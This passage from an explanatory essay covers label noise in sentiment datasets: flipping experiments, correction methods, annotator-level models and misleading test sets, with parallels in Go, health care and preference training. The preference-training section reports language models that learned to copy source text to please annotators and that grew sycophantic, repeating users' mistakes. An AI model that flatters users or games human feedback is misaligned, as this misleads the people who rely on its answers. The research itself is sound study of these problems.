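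Corrections also tend to bring a dataset's labels closer to the predictions of the model that selected them for review, because people see only the labels to which that model assigned a low probability. Chong and colleagues therefore warn against using their method to clean a test set for comparing different types of model, since the cleaned labels may favour models similar to the one that selected them.

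## Experiments that train models on noisy or disputed labels

Audits leave many wrong labels in place, so a model trained on a published dataset usually learns from some of them. The harm depends on how many wrong labels there are, but more on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

Most sentiment classifiers give each label a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the recorded label). Take a group of reviews that look alike to the model, and suppose annotators labelled a share q of them positive. If the model gives these reviews a probability f of being positive, its average loss on them is

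−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = q. Given enough data, the model therefore learns how often annotators labeled such reviews "positive", whether or not those labels were right.

Now suppose that the correct label is positive with probability p, and that someone flips a random fraction e of all the labels. A recorded "positive" is either a true positive that was left alone or a true negative that was flipped, so

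q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the model learns 0.74, so it is less confident but still predicts "positive". The prediction stays the same for any e below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the model learns to predict the opposite label.

Random label flips also increase the amount of data a model needs. At a flip rate of e = 0.4, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.58, so its distance from 0.5 shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08. Chance error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one fifth as wide takes at least 25 times as many examples.

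With more than two classes, a model can still learn from mostly wrong labels if the correct label remains the most common one. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) gave a random wrong topic to 70% of the articles in a news collection with four topics. An article therefore had a 30% chance of keeping its correct label and about a 23% chance of getting each wrong one. The accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, fell by only about 10%.

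Lopsided errors shift the boundary between classes. If annotators call 30% of negative reviews positive but never make the reverse mistake, a review with probability p of being positive will be labeled positive with probability 0.3 + 0.7p, which passes 0.5 when p is only 0.29. A model trained on these labels will call some reviews positive that are 70% likely to be negative, although it will still get the clear cases right.

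Label errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of text than when they are spread evenly. Suppose annotators label 60% of sarcastic complaints positive and make no other mistakes. A model that can recognise such complaints learns to give them a 0.6 probability of being positive, so it wrongly classifies them as positive. More data labelled the same way only makes that estimate more precise. If one review in ten is a sarcastic complaint, this happens even though only 6% of all labels are wrong. The error rate therefore has to be below half for each kind of text that the model can distinguish, not just for the whole dataset.

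Majority voting magnifies errors that most annotators make. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong label, a model trained on individual labels learns to give that label a probability of 0.6. Training on the majority vote of five annotators raises this to 0.68, and training on the vote of 25 raises it to 0.85.

### Experiments that flip labels at random

Researchers usually study label noise by taking a clean dataset, flipping some of the training labels and testing the model on clean ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues did this in *Learning with Noisy Labels for Sentence-level Sentiment Classification* (2019), using sentences from film, laptop and restaurant reviews. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 50%, the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network, a common type of classifier at the time, fell from about 80% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

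Their correction method, NETAB, uses two linked networks. The first predicts the true sentiment. The second predicts the recorded label by multiplying such predictions by a transition matrix, which works like an annotator's confusion matrix. The first network trains alone for a few rounds, because networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise exceptions. The two then train alternately, the second on all the labels and the first only on sentences whose recorded label matches the model's prediction. NETAB did better than the ordinary network in the flipping experiment, but it assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

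Wang and colleagues also tested more natural errors by giving every sentence the label implied by its review's star rating. NETAB raised accuracy from 66.7% to 70.5% on films, from 77.4% to 79.3% on laptops and from 83.3% to 85.9% on restaurants. Five other correction methods, all designed for images, did worse than the uncorrected network on laptops, and none beat the network on restaurants.

#### Removing the labels that the model finds unlikely

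Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on IMDB film reviews. Their method starts by giving every review the same weight. After every ten passes through the data, it shifts weight from reviews whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than a set threshold to the reviews the model fits best. A review that stays above the threshold gradually loses influence.

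| Labels swapped | Ordinary training | With reweighting | Ordinary, best test score | Reweighting, best test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| 30% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| 45% | 80.7% | 76.9% | 81.1% | 82.6% |

Ordinary training held up well, losing less than four points of accuracy as the share of swapped labels rose from 25% to 40%. Reweighting improved accuracy by at most two points. The last two columns, which the paper emphasises, show the highest test accuracy the model reached at any point in training, but identifying that point requires clean test labels. The middle columns show the accuracy at the point where the model did best on held-back training reviews. By that measure, reweighting did worse than ordinary training when 45% of the labels were swapped.

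The poor result at 45% may come from the choice of stopping point. If a fraction e of the labels is randomly flipped, a model with true accuracy a matches the resulting labels at a rate of e + (1 − 2e)a. If the held-back labels were flipped too, as seems likely, a true difference of 5.7 points (82.6 − 76.9) would appear as only 0.57 points. The held-back set had only 5,000 reviews, so chance could hide a gap that small.

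Reweighting also discounts some correct labels. In a test on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, it removed most or all of the weight from 97% of the mislabelled examples and 3% of the correctly labelled ones. Losing those correct labels is worthwhile when the errors are random. But if annotators have mislabelled most sarcastic complaints, the method will tend to discard the correct labels on those complaints first.

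#### Newer language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), the most recent of these experiments, tested three language models on positive and negative reviews from Yelp.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
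| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2, the largest model, held up best, but size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Qwen2 lost far more accuracy than the smaller GPT-2. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, which suggests that results vary a good deal from one training run to the next. Even adding spelling and grammar mistakes to 40% of the training reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point. All three models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

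#### Why some models collapse at 40%

In theory, given enough data, none of these models should do much worse than before when 40% of the labels are wrong, because most are still right. But the theory treats similar reviews as a group, and a large network can also memorise each review's label. Zhu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on clean texts peaks and then drops sharply as the model memorises the wrong labels.

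The simplest remedy is early stopping, or ending training near the peak. Zhu and colleagues showed that noisy held-back labels are often good enough to find that peak. This fits the formula above, since a more accurate model also matches labels with random flips more often. Early stopping probably explains much of the difference between experiments on the same data. With 40% of the IMDB labels swapped, DistilBERT scored 86.4% when Chen and colleagues chose the stopping point on held-back reviews. The uncorrected BERT in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored about 65%.

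### Mistakes that depend on the text

Annotators don't make mistakes at random, so as well as testing random flips, Zhu and colleagues trained a multilingual version of BERT on news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that simple rules had labelled. One rule assigned a text to the topic "Africa" if it contained the name of an African country or capital, roughly as an annotator who skims might. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with clean labels. These datasets had only one or two thousand training texts, compared with 108,000 in the English news collection, so the experiments differ in more than the type of error.

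The researchers also tested four correction methods, in some cases giving them the true error rates, which a real project would not know. The best method beat plain BERT with early stopping by less than 4 points on randomly flipped labels and less than 1.5 points on errors generated by rules. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) treated BERT's resistance to random flips as established and left random flips out of its tests.

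In a direct comparison on IMDB film reviews, Yuan and colleagues swapped 40% of the training labels, either at random or based on another model's predictions for each review, and tried several correction methods.

| Method | Random flips | Gain over plain BERT | Text-dependent flips | Gain over plain BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 64.9% | – | 74.7% | – |
| Co-teaching | 84.5% | 19.6 | 77.6% | 3.0 |
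| Confident learning | 84.7% | 19.7 | 78.0% | 3.3 |
| SelfMix | 87.1% | 22.2 | 82.4% | 7.8 |

In co-teaching, two networks train together and each picks the most plausible labels for the other to learn from. Auditors have used confident learning to find suspect labels, and SelfMix also separates plausible labels from suspect ones. All three methods work well on random flips but help much less when the errors depend on the text. Plain BERT did better with text-dependent flips than with random ones, perhaps because the text-dependent flips fell mainly on borderline reviews and left the clear ones correct. Text-dependent errors are harder to correct, but they don't always do more damage.

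Zhu and colleagues found that when labels were flipped at random, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one in more than 90% of pairs when training stopped. When a keyword rule produced the errors, the losses of wrong and correct labels overlapped much more. A keyword rule gives similar texts the same wrong label, so the model learns it as easily as it learns the correct ones.

#### Errors that people made

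A model also chose the text-dependent label flips on IMDB, whereas Chong and colleagues used real human errors from the dataset of tweets with both crowd and expert part-of-speech labels. They corrupted the expert labels in several ways. One method inserted individual crowd answers that disagreed with the experts. Another picked workers at random and inserted all of each worker's disagreeing answers, to imitate a poorly trained annotator. A third used the crowd majority's mistakes.

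They then trained the language model DeBERTa on versions with up to 20% of the labels wrong. Accuracy against the expert labels stayed high throughout when the errors were random flips, but fell steadily as the harder kinds of human error increased. This matches what the derivation predicts for mistakes that depend on the text, although tagging words is a different task from judging sentiment.

#### Bringing in a second opinion

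The correction methods described so far use only the texts and their noisy labels. NoiseAL, a system by Yuan and colleagues, also uses GPT-3.5 as an outside source of information. It trains two small models and uses their confidence and losses to sort the data into probably clean and probably mislabelled texts. GPT-3.5 then relabels the probably mislabelled texts, with similar texts from the clean group in the prompt as examples.

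On short film-review sentences with 20% of the labels flipped, the last round of training flagged 682 suspect examples, of which only 170 had the correct label. GPT-3.5's relabelling raised that number to 673. On IMDB with 40% of the labels flipped, NoiseAL scored 91.7% when the flips were random and 90.2% when they depended on the text, close to the 93.0% that BERT reached with clean labels.

Most of the benefit may come from GPT-3.5, which scored 90.8% on the same test when prompted directly, without task-specific training. This is slightly better than the whole system scored when label errors depended on the text. For an ordinary sentiment task, discarding very noisy labels and prompting a good language model may work as well as correcting the labels, and models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5.

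### Models that keep annotators separate

When annotators disagree, the simplest alternative to choosing one label before training is a soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer. A review with three votes for positive and two for negative gets 0.6 instead of "positive". Cross-entropy leads a model to match the share of recorded labels, so training on soft labels has the same ideal result as training on all five votes. Xu and Jurgens describe a variant in which the model learns the gold label and the spread of votes together, to make it less overconfident about ambiguous texts. Soft labels preserve uncertainty that a majority vote would discard, but they don't change which answer has the most votes.

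A model can also predict each annotator individually. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, compared three ways to do this:

- An ensemble trains a separate model for each annotator.
- A multi-label model has a single final layer that predicts all the annotators' labels at once.
- A multi-task model has a shared network that reads the text and a separate final layer, or head, for each annotator.

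Training counts only the labels that annotators gave, so no annotator has to label every text. The developers take a majority vote of the predictions to get one answer. On seven yes-or-no tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions, the multi-task model performed as well as or better than a model trained on majority votes. Disagreement among its heads also matched disagreement among the annotators better than the usual measures of uncertainty. A company could use the disagreement among the heads to identify divisive reviews and send them to a person.

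Using one head per annotator becomes impractical when thousands of people have each labelled only a few texts. Xu and Jurgens describe models that instead represent each annotator by a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding, which is combined with a representation of the text. Annotators with similar labelling habits get similar embeddings, so the model can learn something even about people who labelled few texts.

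#### Grouping annotators by how they label

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, reduce the number of heads by grouping annotators who tend to agree. Unlike methods based on age or gender, theirs needs only anonymous annotator numbers:

1. Calculate kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts they both labelled.
2. Treat 1 − kappa as the distance between them, and sort the annotators into clusters, usually three.
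3. Take a majority vote within each cluster, so that every cluster has its own label for a text.
4. Train an ensemble, multi-label or multi-task model with one output per cluster, and take a majority vote of the outputs.

The sentiment data came from AfriSenti, a collection of tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. Belay and colleagues had individual annotators' labels for 12 languages. In eight of these, the same three people had labelled every tweet, so each person became a cluster. The table shows the other four languages. Scores are macro-F1, measured against the majority label.

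| Language | Annotators | Majority vote | One head per annotator | One head per cluster | Clusters, multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan Arabic | 9 | 50.3 | 33.0 | 52.2 | 44.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 11 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 6 | 26.5 | 32.9 | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 51.9 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 72.6 |

Some of the majority-vote models apparently failed to learn anything, so clustering's advantage may not be as huge as it seems. In the Portuguese data, 66% of tweets are neutral. A model that always answered "neutral" would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1 on that class. Its F1 score would be 0.795 for neutral and zero for the other two classes, and the average is 26.5, exactly the score in the table. The same calculation gives 23.7 for Nigerian Pidgin. For Yorùbá it gives 21.9, which a second table in the paper lists as the majority-vote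 score instead of 51.9.

Across all 12 languages, majority voting averaged 42.7, multi-task models 54.1 and multi-label models 55.1. Four of the majority-vote scores, including the one for Kinyarwanda, are within 0.2 points of what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Without those four languages, majority voting has the highest average, at 52.6, compared with 48.3 for multi-label and 47.9 for multi-task models. But this comparison favors majority voting, because some of the alternatives seem to have failed on the remaining languages. For Hausa, where every method learned, scores ranged only from 77.1 to 78.6, with majority voting at 78.1. The sentiment results therefore don't show that clustering or separate heads improve accuracy when training works.

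#### Predicting annotators without knowing who is right

Even a model that predicts every annotator's labels perfectly would not reveal which labels are correct. Suppose Ann labels all sarcastic complaints negative, while Ben and Cleo label them positive. A model with one head per annotator can learn to predict all three perfectly. Its training loss compares each prediction with that annotator's label, so the loss would be the same whether Ann was right or Ben and Cleo were. A majority vote of the heads would then label the complaints positive, as would a majority vote of the original labels.

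The separate heads are still useful because they preserve how Ann reads sarcasm, which a model trained only on the majority labels would not learn. If the project later obtains the writers' own ratings for a few hundred reviews, it can check which head best matches those ratings on different kinds of text and give that head more weight.

### When the test labels contain the same mistakes

Random label errors in a test set lower a model's measured accuracy. If 5% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 94.2% should score 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.942, or 89.8%. When Chong and colleagues tested a model with that true accuracy on IMDB labels with 5% errors, it scored 90.1%. Such errors affect competing models in much the same way.

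When annotators share an error, a worse model can score higher on their labels by repeating it. For example, a test set might contain 900 plain reviews with correct labels and 100 sarcastic complaints, 60 of which annotators wrongly labelled positive. Two models each classify about 95% of the plain reviews correctly. The first has learned the annotators' error and calls every sarcastic complaint positive, while the second classifies 95% of them correctly.

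| | Matches on plain reviews | Matches on sarcastic complaints | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 855 | 60 | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Understands sarcasm | 855 | 41 | 89.6% | 95.0% |

On sarcastic complaints, the second model matches 38 of the 40 correct labels and, through its own mistakes, three of the 60 wrong ones. A developer who trusted the test would choose the first model. A larger test set would make that choice look more secure. Using the majority vote of five annotators would widen the first model's misleading lead, because 68 of the 100 complaints would then have the wrong label. Early stopping on held-out labels has the same weakness, since it favours the point in training when the model best imitates the annotators.

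Chong and colleagues observed this kind of gap with the tagged tweets. They trained 40 versions of a model on noisy labels and chose the best one using held-out data that was also noisy. They then tested that version on labels with the same kind of errors, and then on the expert labels.

| Errors in the labels | Measured accuracy | Accuracy against experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, from individual workers | 89.3% | 92.8% |
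| 20%, from the majority of the crowd | 89.3% | 82.0% |

The two models have the same measured score, but one is better than its score suggests and the other is much worse. In the second case, using a model to find and correct suspect test labels barely helped, lowering measured accuracy only to 88.5%, still far above the true figure. Using expert labels to choose among the 40 versions didn't help much either, because all of them had learned the crowd's mistakes and the best reached only 82.1%.

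A small set of labels from a different source can expose the gap. If experts label 500 randomly chosen examples, chance would typically shift an accuracy of 82% by about 1.7 points, so a seven-point difference would still show.

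## Parallels in game playing, health care and language-model training

In sentiment analysis, as in many other fields, developers want a model to reach a goal but train it on a record of what people did. How well they can correct for the gap between the goal and the record depends largely on whether anyone can measure the goal without relying on the same behaviour.

| Problem | Goal | Recorded behaviour | Gap between them | Independent measure of the goal |
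|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Winning | Experts' moves | Experts play some weak moves | The result of the game |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Finding the sickest patients | Spending on each patient | Health systems spend less on Black patients who are equally ill | Test results and diagnoses, with some gaps |
| Training language models | Accurate, useful text | People's choices between texts | People reward shortcuts and agreement | Fact-checking, for some claims |
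| Inferring preferences | What a person wants | What the person does | People make systematic mistakes | None without assumptions about how people choose |

### Go: expert moves and game results

Earlier versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by imitating 100,000 games between top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017), and then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned from the rules alone. Its neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Training repeats a cycle:

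1. In each position, the program explores possible continuations, guided by the network. This search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose by itself.
2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

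For comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted both the moves and the winners of professional games more accurately than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training. A developer who compared the two only on how well they predicted human games would have chosen the weaker player.

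A sentiment test can mislead in the same way, by scoring a model that copies annotators' misreadings of sarcasm above one that understands the sarcasm. In Go, the mistake is easy to discover because the two programs can play each other.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from experts' bad moves. The self-taught network also learned from 4.9 million games of its own and from the results of its searches, while the other network was trained on a fixed collection of human games. Silver and colleagues write that expert data may impose a ceiling on performance, but a program can pass this ceiling if training continues with game results. AlphaGo Lee started from human moves and still defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Master, which combined the newer algorithm with human data, beat leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat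 AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and a larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

By analogy, a sentiment project can reasonably start with cheap, imperfect labels if it can later correct the model with something better.

#### Why sentiment has no game result

A finished game of Go has one winner, which a computer can determine from the final position with very little computation, as often as necessary. Winning is also what the program is supposed to do. A computer cannot calculate anything comparable from a hotel review. The guest's rating is a partial independent measure of their attitude, but not every guest gives one, and some misread the scale.

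Having a sentiment model generate its own training data, as AlphaGo Zero did, doesn't solve the problem. The model could write and label reviews, but it would have no outside result, such as the winner of a game, to show when a label was wrong. If it treated "wonderful" as a sure sign of praise, it would use the word in its positive reviews, and training on them would reinforce that association.

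A hotel could check whether people who wrote apparently positive reviews came back. Repeat bookings are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target, so they are less like a game result than they might seem. Some guests return to a hotel they dislike because it is the only one near their office, and others never return to a city they loved.

The average reader's reaction is easier to measure independently, because a project can ask a large random sample of likely readers how the review strikes them. Careless answers would still add noise, but readers cannot all be wrong about their own average reaction the way they can all be wrong about the guest.

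### Health care: cost in place of illness

Health systems in the United States use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (2019). It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care over the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race as an input.

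The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

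The algorithm nevertheless predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts such costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

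The algorithm could have had this problem even if every cost in the data was correct. Neither checking the bills again nor testing the algorithm on new patients' costs would have helped. A sentiment model has the same weakness if developers want to know what writers feel but train and test it on readers' labels, which can be less accurate for some groups of writers than for others.

#### Changing the label

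Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Outcome predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
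| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms found patients with high costs and many illnesses, so each label could seem reasonable on its own. But the proportion of Black patients was almost twice as high with the third label as with the first.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training on a label that combined health and cost, with the same inputs and method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

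The 84% figure probably overstates the new label's benefit somewhat, because the researchers measured the remaining bias by counting chronic conditions, and the label itself seems to have included such a count. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of illness. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so records could understate how ill Black patients are. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but a doctor still has to order them.

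Human review did little to correct the algorithm. Doctors saw information about many of the patients and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The comparison is imperfect because enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other administrative factors. Still, it fits the evidence that people who check a model's suggested labels miss many of its plausible mistakes.

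The main difference from sentiment work is that the hospital already had a better measure in its records. Most sentiment datasets contain only the text and a label, so a team that discovers it has used the wrong target usually has to collect new labels, and by then the people who wrote the texts may be impossible to reach.

### Language models: people's choices in place of quality

Developers often improve a language model by asking annotators to choose between its outputs. In an early example from OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this method to make the language model GPT-2 write positive text. Annotators read a passage from a book and four possible continuations, then picked the most "positive and happy" one.

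In the first stage, a reward model learned to give each continuation a score r that predicted the annotators' choices. It assumed that they would choose continuation b with probability

e^r_b / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

For example, if the scores were 2, 1, 0 and 0, annotators should choose the first continuation 61% of the time. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce continuations with higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept the text fluent.

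After only 5,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the new model's continuations to the original's in 88% of cases. In 77% of cases, they also preferred them to those of a model trained to score well on a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. Product reviews were evidently a poor basis for judging whether a story is happy.

Two annotators picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%, and two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. Training still worked, as expected from statistical theory if much of the disagreement was random.

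#### Summaries that copy

The researchers used the same method to train GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, this time with 60,000 labels for each. The resulting models mostly copied sentences from the original text.

| Result | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Annotators preferred the model's summary to the human-written one | 96% | 84% |
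| Annotators preferred the model's summary to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries in a sample of 30, as judged by the researchers | 26 | 29 |

Copying helps accuracy, since a sentence taken from an article is usually true to it. The original GPT-2 accurately summarised only 6 of 30 Reddit posts and 6 of 30 articles. A model trained first on human-written summaries and then on annotators' choices copied much less, but it accurately summarised only 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 articles. Annotators were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but were given no instructions about copying.

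Accuracy alone doesn't explain why annotators so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators mainly checked for copying because this let them work quickly. The annotators had apparently rewarded summaries for being easy to verify, although the researchers wanted good ones.

This shortcut resembles skimming reviews for the word "wonderful", but such shortcuts can do more damage when a model writes text than when it classifies text. A sentiment classifier that relies on "wonderful" makes mistakes only on reviews that use the word misleadingly. Reinforcement learning trains a model to write text that scores higher, so a modest preference for copying can grow until the model copies almost everything.

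Asking the same annotators to evaluate the finished model would not have exposed the problem, since they liked its summaries. The researchers found it by measuring how much of each summary came from the source. They suggest asking annotators to describe or correct a summary's faults instead of choosing the best of four summaries. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still accept that each has found a real one. The researchers also blame collecting labels continuously during training, which made careless annotators hard to detect in time. These explanations are sensible, but the researchers did not test the proposed remedies.

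#### Answers that agree with the user

Annotators may also reward a chatbot for telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this in a public Anthropic dataset of annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false claim. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the annotator's preferred answer from these features and was right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing.

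Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of an annotator's choice, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful answers.

In a more direct test, the researchers wrote or collected 266 common misconceptions. For each, crowd workers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer for 45% of the most difficult misconceptions.

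The same reward model preferred agreement to a brief correction 95% of the time. However, the brief corrections gave no explanation, and each agreeing answer was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, so the result mixes a preference for agreement with a preference for detailed, persuasive writing.

Training on such preferences made some kinds of sycophancy worse, but not all. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to users' opinions and repeated their mistakes. In a separate test, using the reward model to choose the best of several answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so annotators' choices cannot have been the only cause.

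Someone can check whether a user's factual claim is true, but the crowd workers in this experiment had no internet access. Giving annotators time and tools to check facts could correct some of their shared mistakes. Sentiment labels can't be checked this way, because no reference work records the attitude of a particular hotel guest.

#### How much annotators' preferences still matter

Recent evidence suggests that annotators prefer answers that agree with the user, but less strongly than is often supposed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. It also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a true statement is not a fault. The table shows how the preferred answers compared with the alternatives.

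| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues analysed, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time when the two answers differed in agreeableness, compared with about 52% in Community Alignment.

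Part of this preference is justified. In HH-RLHF, the difference was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. The preference is more worrying when the user has made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. For those claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of the variation to who the annotators were and what they had to judge. That seems likely, but the datasets also contain different conversations and answers, so the comparison can't show how much the annotation method mattered.

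*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies sycophancy, then measures how strongly training examples match it. OLMo 3 was the only model tested whose preference data, drawn from annotators' comparisons, matched the pattern more strongly than the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training. Sycophancy may therefore not come from annotators' comparisons alone, although people's tastes may also have influenced the example answers.

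Replacing annotators with a language model doesn't necessarily remove bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an automated judge whose written criteria either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised these values. The researchers had searched for values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values changed agreement in both directions. Even so, the result shows that the wording of a judge's criteria can introduce bias, much as annotation guidelines can.

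The study's largest effect came from information given to models after training, a cause that better annotation alone would not address. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points.

The evidence for remedies is uneven. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the Claude 2 reward model selected truthful answers more often when the conversation it was scoring began with a user asking for the truth, but its selections were still far less truthful than those of an ideal judge that always favoured the truth. In the Meta study, criteria that play down supportiveness also helped a little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that agreement does not earn too much reward where users need correction. Their comparison of datasets supports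 these proposals only indirectly, because it measures people's choices and not the behaviour of models trained on them.

Rebalancing is also harder for sentiment models. To give more weight to cases where agreement is wrong, developers first have to know which claims are false. A sentiment project could likewise give more weight to sarcastic complaints, but if annotators have mislabelled most of them, the extra weight would reinforce the mistake.

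### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, instead of asking them to label or choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine what people want, however much of it a program observes.

A person can be modelled as two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R describes how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π = p(R), which is what the person does in every possible situation. A program can observe only π, and many combinations of p and R produce the same π.

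Suppose Mara always books the quiet hotel instead of the lively one. At least three explanations fit:

| What Mara values | How she chooses | What she books |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Rationally, taking the option she values most | The quiet hotel |
| Noise | Anti-rationally, taking the option she values least | The quiet hotel |
| Neither | By a fixed rule that ignores her values | The quiet hotel |

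The opposite explanation exists for any person, not just for Mara. For each planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

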